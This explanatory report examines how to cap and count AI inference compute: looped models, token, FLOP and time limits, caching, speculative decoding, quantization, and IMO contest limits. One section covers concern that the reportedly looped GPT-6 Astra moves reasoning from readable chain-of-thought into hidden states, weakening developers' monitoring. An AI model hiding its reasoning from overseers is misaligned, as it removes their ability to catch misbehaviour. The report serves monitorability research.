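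The number of loops can also vary within one answer. In one experiment, Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping on a token once a further loop barely changed its prediction. It scored 5.56 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 5.63 without early stopping. It used about 3.5 more loops per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, so two answers of the same length could take different amounts of computation.

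### Looping and feeding hidden states back

Looping is one kind of latent reasoning, in which a model keeps intermediate steps as hidden states instead of writing them out. A method called Coconut uses another kind, which is easier to count. It feeds the model's last hidden state back in as though it were the next token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) calls this approach horizontal, because it lengthens the sequence, and calls looping vertical.

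A Coconut step produces no readable text, but it takes up a position in the sequence, adds an entry to the KV cache and requires a forward pass. An operator can add these positions to the token count, as providers already do with reasoning text they hide from customers. Estimating two FLOPs per parameter for each position then still gives roughly the right total compute.

Looping adds no positions to the sequence, so a token count does not reflect it. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes adding loops to an existing model. With 14 loops over a 100-token text, the sequence was still 100 positions long. The number of times the block ran is available only from the operator's software.

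### What OpenAI has confirmed about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of GPT-6 Astra but meant the model would reveal less of its reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, two days later. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

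Safety researchers were alarmed because looping can move some of a model's reasoning out of the text that developers read to catch misbehavior and into hidden states. Several experts in Kahn (2026), *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. In the same statement, he called the monitoring of written reasoning fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Reece (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Astra*.

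Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture. Those remarks come close to confirming that part of Astra loops, but they don't include a loop count or the share of layers that repeat. On 5 December, the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped model.

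*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Either looping or better training could cause such an improvement. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they predict text more accurately, and after some architectural changes.

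Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter written reasoning. He finds it more plausible that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so backtracks less. He points out that within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody concludes that Sol hides its reasoning.

The difference between the two explanations matters for a budget because they imply different amounts of computation for the same token count. If Astra makes fewer mistakes, its shorter answers take less computation. If it loops more, extra arithmetic per token offsets some of the saving from using fewer tokens.

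Elapsed time is weak evidence against Astra running many additional loops per token. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that in simulations of computer tasks Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Running many additional loops in sequence would have slowed every token. But Astra may also have written fewer tokens or run on faster hardware, so the figures don't rule out looping.

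Pachocki's factor of two limits how many sequential steps the model takes per token, but not how many of those steps reuse weights. Huginn with 32 loops of its block would stay within that limit when compared with Llama 3 70B, because it is 1.65 times as deep as Llama's 80 layers. Depth also doesn't determine how much arithmetic a model does per token. Despite being deeper, Huginn at 32 loops needs fewer FLOPs per token than Llama (1.0 × 10¹¹ instead of 1.4 × 10¹¹) because its layers are narrower.

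### How many loops are useful

For language models, the evidence so far favours a small number of loops. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, with one to four loops, on the same 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, the version with one loop scored 43.0%, the version with two loops 64.4%, and the version with three loops 27.6%.

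The drop at three loops probably comes in part from the way this model loops. Ordinarily a token must finish one loop before starting the next. LoopCoder-v2 instead gives each token the previous token's state from the previous loop. This lets the chips run different loops for neighbouring tokens in the same forward pass, but each token works from slightly wrong information. Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch was about the same size at every loop, while the benefit of looping shrank after the second. Ordinary looping doesn't have this mismatch, so the result doesn't show that it would also do worse at three loops.

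Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, does loop in the ordinary way. Its developers also settled on two passes, through a stack of 22 layers. According to Raschka, they found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the computation. Huginn's returns diminish more slowly. Its ARC-Easy score rose by 31 percentage points between one loop and eight, and by another 4 between eight and 32.

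Small models that solve puzzles can benefit from far more steps. The best known, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters. It starts with a proposed answer and revises it up to 16 times, updating a hidden state several times before each revision (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) let a 5-million-parameter model of this type run for 512 steps instead of 16, which raised the number of puzzles it solved at some point from 744 to 919 out of 1,000. Each step consists of three rounds of seven updates, and each update passes through two layers, so the model computes 42 layers per step and about 21,500 in sequence over 512 steps. Half of the puzzles it first solved after step 16 took more than 43 steps. The model never lost a solution it had found, but a version with attention lost 16 of its 875.

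*Form Follows Function* (2026) reports a similar result for a related model, which trains with about 20 steps and can run for about 20,000 afterwards. With extra steps, it solved 97.5% of a set of very hard Sudokus. But *Random Recursive Models* (2026) describes earlier networks that gave worse answers when they ran too far past the number of steps they had trained on, a problem known as overthinking.

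Chen's experiments suggest why puzzles benefit from so many steps. One task asks whether a path connects two points in a network, and each loop can carry information across only one link. Accuracy rose sharply from chance once the number of loops matched the length of the path. A hard Sudoku similarly needs a long chain of deductions, each dependent on earlier ones, and the process can settle on the correct grid.

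Most tokens in ordinary text don't need a chain that long. But Huginn did benefit from more loops when its prompt contained more material. On a harder set of science questions, its accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, and after about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples.

### How much computation a token cap can miss

For an open model, anyone can calculate the effect. Raschka estimates that about a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are in its input and output tables. Leaving out the input table, the model uses about

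2 × (0.375 + 2 × 2.25) billion = 9.75 billion FLOPs

per token. With a single pass it would use 5.25 billion, so the second loop multiplies the arithmetic by about 1.9.

For a given number of tokens, looping saves memory for weights but not arithmetic. As Raschka explains, two passes through 22 layers take about as much computation as one pass through 44 distinct layers. They also use as much KV cache, because each pass stores its own keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, but the model did worse. Kahn describes looping as a way to reduce the computing power each prompt requires, and it does reduce total computation if the looped model replaces a larger one or writes shorter answers.

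Outsiders can set only a rough limit on Astra's FLOPs per token, by assuming that its layers do as much arithmetic as GPT-4's. Twice the depth would then mean about twice the FLOPs per token. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model's layers, and Pachocki's statement doesn't cover it. On current evidence, looping distorts token caps less in deployed systems than ordinary differences in model size do, such as the almost ninefold gap between dense models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

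In principle, the distortion has no upper limit. Huginn already covers a 14-fold range with one set of weights, and the retrofitting experiments show that a developer can add loops to a finished model. A provider could therefore raise the computation per token without changing the tokenizer or the number of parameters. If language models learned to benefit from extra steps as the puzzle models do, an agent could use hundreds of times as much computation under the same token cap.

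A time cap limits ordinary looping because the loops run one after another. At two bytes per weight, an H100 has to fetch 7 gigabytes of Huginn's weights per token with one loop and 100 gigabytes with 32. Fetching alone takes at least 2 milliseconds per token with one loop and 30 milliseconds with 32, so a 10,000-token answer would take at least 21 seconds with one loop and about five minutes with 32.

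A time cap also mostly misses LoopCoder-v2's parallel loops. Neighbouring tokens share each fetch of the weights, so two loops take nearly the same time as one but require about twice the arithmetic. This works as long as the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, which they usually do during decode. A FLOP cap would count both kinds of looping.

### Disclosing or fixing the loop count

If a model always runs the same number of loops, a tester can convert its tokens into FLOPs almost as easily as for a dense model. The tester needs to know both the loop count and how many parameters are in the repeated layers. Huginn does 1.4 times as much arithmetic at two loops as at one, compared with 1.9 times for Nanbeige, because a larger share of Huginn's parameters is outside the repeated layers. For a mixture-of-experts model, the conversion would need the number of active parameters inside and outside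 the loop.

If the number of loops varies from token to token, the provider would have to report the total for each answer. The formula then becomes

FLOPs ≈ 2 × (fixed parameters × tokens + looped parameters × total loops).

Suppose Huginn generates 10,000 tokens and averages 12 loops per token, or 120,000 loops in total. This takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. A tester who knew only that the maximum was 32 loops per token would have to assume 10¹⁵ FLOPs, two and a half times the actual number. The operator could easily count the loops because its software controls them, but outsiders would still need a way to check the reported total.

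Requiring a fixed loop count would make every token from one model use about the same compute, apart from attention. It would also prevent the model from saving compute by stopping early on easy tokens, though early stopping isn't yet dependable. When Chen let a model learn when to stop, it barely increased its loops for harder problems, and it did no better than chance on paths of eight or more links. Chen therefore sets the number of loops externally, as a separate budget.

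Fixing the loop count wouldn't make tokens comparable between models, because a developer could get the same arithmetic per token by adding distinct layers or widening the existing ones, which would add parameters. To limit computation, a tester would do better to cap total FLOPs and use the disclosed loop count to calculate them.

Someone who wants to limit unwritten reasoning needs to know how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of this, building on work at Google DeepMind. It accompanies Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks AI companies to share evidence of how their designs affect monitoring. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a loose disclosure of this kind. A precise depth figure would show how long a chain of hidden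 steps each token allows, but a FLOP cap would still require parameter and loop counts.

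## Counting FLOPs for one answer under caching, speculative decoding and quantization

The main argument for a FLOP cap is that it lets a tester compare models of different sizes. Excluding attention, 10¹⁵ FLOPs are enough for about 7,100 tokens from a dense model with 70 billion parameters or 62,500 from one with 8 billion, and the tester can see which model performs better with the same compute. A tester with only one model doesn't need to convert to FLOPs. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts the proposals its model generates, because they are similar in length and FLOPs rise in proportion to their number.

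### Comparing model sizes at equal FLOPs

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell and colleagues (2024) used FLOPs to test whether extra inference can replace a larger model. They gave a small model more computation on mathematics questions, which it used either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search among candidate solutions scored by a second model. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once.

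To equalise the totals, they counted six FLOPs per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters, both its training and its inference take *M* times as many FLOPs. The small model can spend the entire difference on inference, which allows it

*M* + 3 × (*M* − 1) ÷ *R*

times its normal inference computation. Here *R* is the number of tokens a model generates in use divided by the number it trained on. With *M* = 14, the formula gives about 258 times the normal computation at *R* = 0.16, 63 times at *R* = 0.79 and 16 times at *R* = 22, the three values they tested.

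Extra inference with the small model generally worked better on easy and medium questions, or when *R* was small, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, or when *R* was large. A cap on inference alone doesn't count training FLOPs, so the small model would get only 14 times its normal computation. That is close to the case with *R* = 22, so the small model's advantage depends heavily on counting the training FLOPs it saves.

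Later studies found that the better choice depends on the task. *AgentTTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks with several stages, such as finding relevant passages and then answering a question from them. A 70-billion-parameter model was best at finding the passages. Given good passages, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters answered better than the large one at budgets below about 10¹⁴ FLOPs. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that extra inference was more effective than a larger model at equal FLOPs in recommendation systems.

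Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that comparisons at equal FLOPs overrate small models because they ignore the time chips spend reading the KV cache. Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B stores 3.5 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens, while Qwen3-32B, with more than 50 times as many parameters, stores 8. They converted each memory read into the number of operations the chip could have done in the same time and added this to the FLOPs. Counting FLOPs alone, models of every size were the best choice at some budget on competition mathematics. With memory reads included, the 14-billion-parameter model beat those with 4 and 8 billion even at budgets that allowed only low accuracy. The calculation assumes batches so large that reading the weights adds almost no time per request, so it doesn't describe a model that serves one user.

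### Formulas, profilers and chip counters

A tester can calculate FLOPs from a model's architecture or record them while the model runs. A calculated count depends on what the formula leaves out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts six FLOPs per active parameter for each training token and omits attention, which made up only about 2% of the total. *ForgeTrain* (2026) adds up the operations in each layer, and attention makes up 26.5% of its count for a model with 130 million parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, 18.3% of the count comes from a small extra layer that drafts further tokens, which a formula for the main network would miss.

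In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the FLOPs used by small, looped puzzle-solving models with a profiler, which is software that records the operations a program executes. They counted every call to the model, replayed sample calls under PyTorch's FlopCounterMode to measure the FLOPs in each, and multiplied the FLOPs per call by the number of calls. The total includes the FLOPs used on candidate answers that the system later rejected. A token count would be useless here because a completed Sudoku always has the same length. An average puzzle took 0.38 trillion FLOPs with plain looping and 1.12 trillion with the full search method, which raised accuracy from 87.9% to 99.8%. Both figures largely omit operations other than matrix multiplications, because FlopCounterMode mainly covers those.

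*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) uses a counter built into the chip that registers all activity in the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. The counter includes multiplications by zeros that the software adds to fill fixed-size blocks, and it misses work done elsewhere on the chip.

Published FLOP counts may mix methods. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI hardware and software, calculates FLOPs with a formula for GPU runs but uses counts recorded by the compiler for runs on Google's TPUs. If a model's active parameter count is unavailable, the formula uses the total count, which overstates the FLOPs for sparse models.

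### A cached prompt

Suppose Llama 3 70B reads a 20,000-token prompt and writes a 10,000-token answer. Reading takes 2.80 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for the weights and 0.52 × 10¹⁵ for attention. Writing takes 1.40 × 10¹⁵ for the weights and 0.66 × 10¹⁵ for attention, because each new token also attends to the whole prompt. The total is 5.38 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

If the operator still has the KV cache for the first 19,000 prompt tokens from an earlier request, the model has to process only the last 1,000. Reading the prompt then takes 0.19 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs instead of 3.32 × 10¹⁵, and the total drops to 2.25 × 10¹⁵. About a quarter of the FLOPs for writing the answer still come from relating new tokens to the cached ones.

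Caching matters much more for an agent. The agent in the earlier example added 1,000 tokens in each of 100 turns. If Llama 3 70B processes each token once and keeps the cache, the run takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. If it reprocesses the entire conversation at every turn, the run takes 1.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 42 times as many, for the same text.

A formula can depend on how the model is served. The formula Wang and colleagues used counts the prompt once, no matter how many answers the model samples from it. For a 10,000-token prompt and 50 answers of 100 tokens each, it gives 15,000 tokens, while a system without a shared cache would process 505,000.

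### Drafting and checking tokens

Speculative decoding makes a large model generate text faster by having a much smaller model draft several tokens one after another. The large model then processes all of them in a single forward pass, which gives its own probabilities at every position.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, devised a rule for accepting drafted tokens that leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Let *p* be the large model's probability for a drafted token and *q* the small model's. The software keeps the token if *p* is at least *q*, and otherwise keeps it with probability *p* ÷ *q*. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did. If it accepts the whole draft, the large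 model's pass supplies one more token.

If the software accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, a check of *g* drafted tokens yields on average

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*g* = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

tokens. With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, this is 3.36. The large model has to process five positions to get them, so it does 5 ÷ 3.36, or about 1.5, times the normal arithmetic per token.

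The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The third column also gives the greatest possible speedup if drafting takes no time and a check takes no longer than an ordinary step.

| Acceptance rate | Drafted tokens | Tokens per check | Large model's arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.2 times normal |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.36 | 1.5 times |
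| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.86 | 1.6 times |

The first row is based on a trivial drafter that only looks up which token most often follows the last one. Leviathan and colleagues found that about 20% of its guesses were acceptable to T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, when it translated English into German. By their formula, this gives a 25% speedup but requires more than three times the arithmetic. With proper draft models, T5-XXL ran two to three times as fast. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) lists the acceptance rates they measured with those models as 0.53 to 0.82.

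Speculative decoding can produce an answer faster despite doing more arithmetic because decode speed is usually limited by memory access. The large model reads its weights once per check, so at 3.36 tokens per check it reads 70% less weight data for the same answer. For the 10,000-token answer from Llama 3 70B, it runs about 2,975 checks instead of 10,000 steps, but its FLOPs for writing the answer rise from 2.06 × 10¹⁵ to 3.06 × 10¹⁵. A draft model with a billion parameters would add only about 0.02 × 10¹⁵, excluding attention.

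The speedup from speculative decoding depends on spare arithmetic capacity. With 122 users on the machine from the earlier example, checking five positions per user means processing 610 positions per pass. That is twice the number at which an H100 spends equal time on arithmetic and on fetching the weights. By Erdil's simplest formula for the time per step, which leaves out KV caches and communication between chips, a check would take about twice as long as an ordinary step. This lowers the maximum speedup for four drafted tokens from 3.36-fold to about 1.7-fold.

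### Speculative decoding in sparse models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a check has to fetch the experts for every drafted token, and earlier work predicted that this would cancel much of the gain from speculative decoding for a single user. Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten sparse models with 30 billion to a trillion parameters, using three drafted tokens per check, in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*. Many of the newer models, which have many small experts, gained most at or near a batch size of one. Mixtral, which has eight large experts per layer, behaved as the earlier work predicted.

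Part of the reason is that neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. In Qwen3-30B, adjacent tokens shared 43% of their experts, compared with 12% if the router had chosen independently for each token. Checking four positions took 19.5 different experts per layer, while the formula for equally popular experts predicts 29. The chip also fetched expert weights about twice as fast as attention weights, so the experts made up 67% of the model's weights but only 33% of the running time. Ranjan and colleagues measured the running-time share on an H100 with 8-bit weights.

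As a result, a check of four positions took only 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step with 8-bit weights, and 1.6 times as long with 16-bit weights. The overlap in the experts that positions use reduces memory reads but not arithmetic, because each position still goes through eight experts. The check therefore does about four times the FLOPs of an ordinary step.

Amankulov and Mamatin (2026), in *The Limits of Speculation*, estimated how much a perfect choice of draft length could gain for a related model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with a single user. They calculated the best draft length at every point in finished answers to mathematics questions. Even when drafts could have up to 12 tokens, the best ones averaged 2.8, of which the model accepted about 2.1, and the speedup levelled off at 2.34. Each check also produces one extra token, so the large model would process 3.8 positions for every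 3.1 tokens of output. A well-chosen draft length thus keeps the additional arithmetic to roughly 20%, but the calculation requires knowing the text in advance, which a real system can't do.

Amankulov and Mamatin's timings also show that delay depends little on the amount of arithmetic. Going from one drafted token to ten multiplied the positions per check by 5.5 but the median time by only 1.5. A check with four drafted tokens was faster than one with three (10.9 milliseconds against 12.6), despite requiring 25% more arithmetic. A change in how the software runs work on the chip may explain the drop, but they couldn't confirm this.

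### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. The network still performs the same number of multiplications, so the operation count doesn't change. At 8 bits, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes instead of 140, and eight H100s can read it from memory in about 2.7 milliseconds instead of 5.3. If the chips also do the arithmetic in 8 bits, an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second. Some systems store the weights in 8 or 4 bits but convert them back to 16 before multiplying, which reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic time.

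Caching and speculative decoding don't change the probability of each answer, but quantization changes it slightly by rounding the model's weights. A quantized model is therefore strictly a different model, and testers should report its score separately.

### Executed and nominal operations

A FLOP cap can count either the operations the hardware executes or a nominal amount, which is a standard number of FLOPs per token for the architecture multiplied by the number of tokens in the prompt and answer. The table compares the two counts for the Llama 3 70B example. The nominal count includes attention and counts the full prompt once. The last column assumes that the machine serves a single user.

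| Serving method | Executed FLOPs | Nominal FLOPs | Large model's weight data read while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cached prompt, one token at a time | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 terabytes |
| Cached prompt | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 1,400 terabytes |
| Cached prompt and speculative decoding | 3.27 × 10¹⁵ | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 417 terabytes |
| The same with 8-bit weights | 3.27 × 10¹⁵ | 5.38 × 10¹⁵ | 208 terabytes |

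Counting executed FLOPs rewards caching, which is reasonable because caching avoids real work, but it penalises speculative decoding. An operator who wanted to fit more text under the cap would switch speculative decoding off. The customer would then wait longer for the same answer, and the chips would read more than three times as much weight data.

The number of FLOPs executed also depends on how predictable the answer's wording is. With four drafted tokens, the large model does 1.2 times the normal arithmetic per token at 90% acceptance and 2.2 times at 60%. A hard cap on executed FLOPs would therefore stop an answer with unusual wording after little more than half as many tokens as a predictable one. The count can also depend on demand from other customers, since a busy operator may delete a cached prompt and have to process it again.

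A nominal count avoids these variations, and developers already use it to report how efficiently they train. Beam's developers leave recomputation, which means discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later, out of their count. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that such a measure tracks useful progress rather than total operations. For an agent, the rule has to specify whether resent text counts again. Counting each token once, as Anthropic's task budgets do, keeps the result independent of caching.

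A nominal count gives providers an incentive to do work that the formula omits. A provider could add loops, run more experts than the published average, or generate several answers and return only the best. The formula can include all of these if the provider discloses them, but an undisclosed extra loop would not raise the nominal count, whereas it would raise an honestly reported executed count.

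Still, when a model's weights are public, the nominal count is harder to manipulate than the executed count. Anyone can calculate the nominal FLOPs per token, so only the token count and the use of the published model need verifying. The executed count must be measured on the operator's machines for every answer, and the operator must decide how to divide the work of a shared batch among its users. The operator also chooses the profiler, so two honest operators could report different totals for the same answer. For a closed model, both counts depend on information from the provider, but the architecture figures behind the nominal count need checking only when the model changes.

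A cloud company could roughly check a FLOP count without looking inside the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes multiplying each chip's peak rate by its utilization and time in use. This gives an upper bound on the computation in any one of a customer's jobs, but a chip's total doesn't show how much went to a particular answer.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and computation, because a developer can lower one while raising the other. Speculative decoding has a legitimate reason to use more computation, which is to generate an answer faster, so a high count of executed FLOPs alone is poor evidence that an operator gave a model extra resources.

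A nominal count that includes all generated tokens, with loops disclosed, is usually better for comparing models on the same task. An executed count suits experiments like that of Shi and colleagues, where the testers run everything themselves and the methods do different amounts of work before producing an answer of fixed length.

### Adding operations at different precision

A tester can add 8-bit and 16-bit operations together if the cap is meant to limit how much calculation goes into an answer, since an 8-bit version of a model performs the same steps with slightly less accurate numbers. The total doesn't work for estimating chip time, though, because 8-bit operations can run about twice as fast as 16-bit ones on an H100.

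Counting each 8-bit operation as half an operation would reduce the 3.27 × 10¹⁵ operations in the table's last row to about 1.64 × 10¹⁵, if the chips also did the arithmetic in 8 bits. But a provider could then double the length of its answers within the same budget by lowering the precision. The factor of two also applies only to chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic, and it leaves out much of the benefit of lower precision during decode, which comes from reading fewer bytes.

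Reports of utilization have the same problem. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always measures it against the chip's 16-bit peak, so an efficient run with 8-bit arithmetic could in principle exceed 100%. Some quantized models calculate with integers instead of floating-point numbers. A cap in FLOPs, read literally, would not count those multiplications, so whoever writes the rule needs to state which number formats it covers.

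## Time limits at the Mathematical Olympiad, and parallel computation

Enforcing a time limit takes only a clock, with no rule about which operations to count. People also work under time limits, so time seems the natural unit for comparing a system with a person. A time limit also restricts how long a system can act before somebody reviews what it has done, which a token limit doesn't do because it leaves out the hours that an agent's programs run.

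The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for pre-university students, is a good test of this case. Contestants have 4.5 hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. AI companies have tried the same problems every summer since 2024, and they have reported far more detail about time than about computation.

### From three days to four and a half hours

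Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes, and the others took up to three days.

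The reported times also exclude translating the problems into formal language, which people did by hand. The 19 seconds AlphaGeometry 2 took on the geometry problem began after that translation. AlphaProof kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them, and used the proofs it found to improve its own network until it could solve the original. The three days include this training, which a count of the tokens in the final proof would leave out.

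A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official problem text and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. They credit "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering.

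OpenAI reached the same score with an experimental model. It didn't officially enter and ran its own test on the published problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the rules were those for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Noam Brown, a member of the team, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the result "involved scaling up parallel compute", with several agents working together, but he wouldn't describe the technique. The team also used a lot of computation on the sixth problem, for which the model returned no answer.

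Neither company disclosed how many lines of reasoning it ran in parallel, or the type and number of chips it used. The drop from three days to 4.5 hours therefore shows that answers came sooner, but not whether they took less computation. Three days is 16 times the students' 4.5-hour session, so if the 2024 work could have been divided perfectly among chips, using 16 times as many would have brought it within the students' limit with no improvement in the method.

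The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in a statement quoted by The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, that the IMO could not validate the methods or the amount of compute used, whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. Its graders certified that Google's proofs were correct, but not how Google's system produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* likens generating many solutions and submitting the best to having several students work separately and hand in only the strongest paper. Human contestants would probably score higher under that rule too.

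In 2026 several systems reached 42 points. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports perfect scores from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Companies received the problems after the students had finished, and the companies had to submit their answers by a set deadline. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote's model was the lightest of its family. According to *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026), RedNote built special software around a branch of this model to generate proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them. A deadline limits how long such a loop can run, but not how many proofs it can develop in parallel.

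Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 problems with a different kind of limit, 256,000 output tokens per solution, and no tools. It also scored 42. At the 70 tokens a second of the Llama example, a solution of the maximum length would take about an hour, which would fit easily into a student's session. However, the limit applied to each attempt rather than each problem. When an attempt ran out of tokens, which happened for one solution, Anthropic tried again at a lower effort level.

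| Year | System | Score | Limit or time taken | What the developer disclosed about parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | minutes to three days | training on many variations of a problem |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 4.5 hours a session | several solutions explored at once, number not given |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 4.5 hours a session | several agents, number not given |
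| 2026 | RedNote's model and software | 42 | organisers' deadline | recursive generation and checking of proofs |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | 256,000 output tokens a solution | each solution written in a single response |

A student has 4.5 hours for three problems, an average of 90 minutes each. Even without running many attempts per problem, an operator can give each problem the full 4.5 hours by assigning it to a separate copy of the model.

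### Work that splits and work that waits

Steps are serial if each depends on the result of the one before, and parallel if they can run at the same time. The tokens within one model's answer are serial. The lemmas of a proof are also serial when each builds on the last, and a repair to a program is serial when it has to wait for a test to finish. Searching a large database is mostly parallel, since one agent can read the first half while another reads the second.

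Separate attempts at the same problem are also parallel. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If attempts were independent, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would find a solution in 92% of cases with 50 simultaneous attempts, in about the time of the slowest one. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The system also has to recognise a correct solution among the 50. Lean checks AlphaProof's proofs, but a system that writes proofs in ordinary prose has to grade them itself.

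The benefit of parallel attempts depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with several short ones and found that splitting the tokens helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. It helped least on tasks where the environment keeps its state between steps, such as command-line tasks and software repair. This is probably because each new attempt at a repair starts with the original files, so the agent has to read the code and set up its tests again before it can make progress.

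Agents can also divide one task among themselves. For work that doesn't grow when it is divided, Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computer science, gives the time with *n* workers as a fraction of the time with one:

*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*,

where *s* is the share of the work that has to run serially. Even with unlimited workers, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ *s*.

Anthropic measured such speedups with teams of Claude Opus 5 agents. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 2.2 times as fast as a single agent. By Amdahl's law, this corresponds to a serial share of about 32%, so no number of agents would be more than about three times as fast as one. But the team used more tokens, so part of that 32% must be duplicated work and messages between agents, which better coordination might reduce.

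On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, five agents were 5.6 times as fast as one agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. The speedup could exceed the number of agents because each team member could use at most a million tokens, so the five together had half the single agent's budget. Increasing the team from five agents to ten improved accuracy but saved little more time. Ten agents were 5.9 times as fast as the single agent, and their accuracy of 93.6% was 3.1 percentage points above the best single-agent result.

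Far larger teams are possible when the work divides well. Suppose 950 agents search DNA databases for 21 hours, each reading a different part. If all of them run throughout, that is

950 × 21 = 19,950 agent-hours,

or about two years and three months of continuous work for one agent. A time cap would register 21 hours in both cases if it stopped the single agent there. Cutting the cap to 4.5 hours wouldn't necessarily prevent the search, since about 4,430 agents could do the same number of agent-hours in that time.

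### The price of more serial steps

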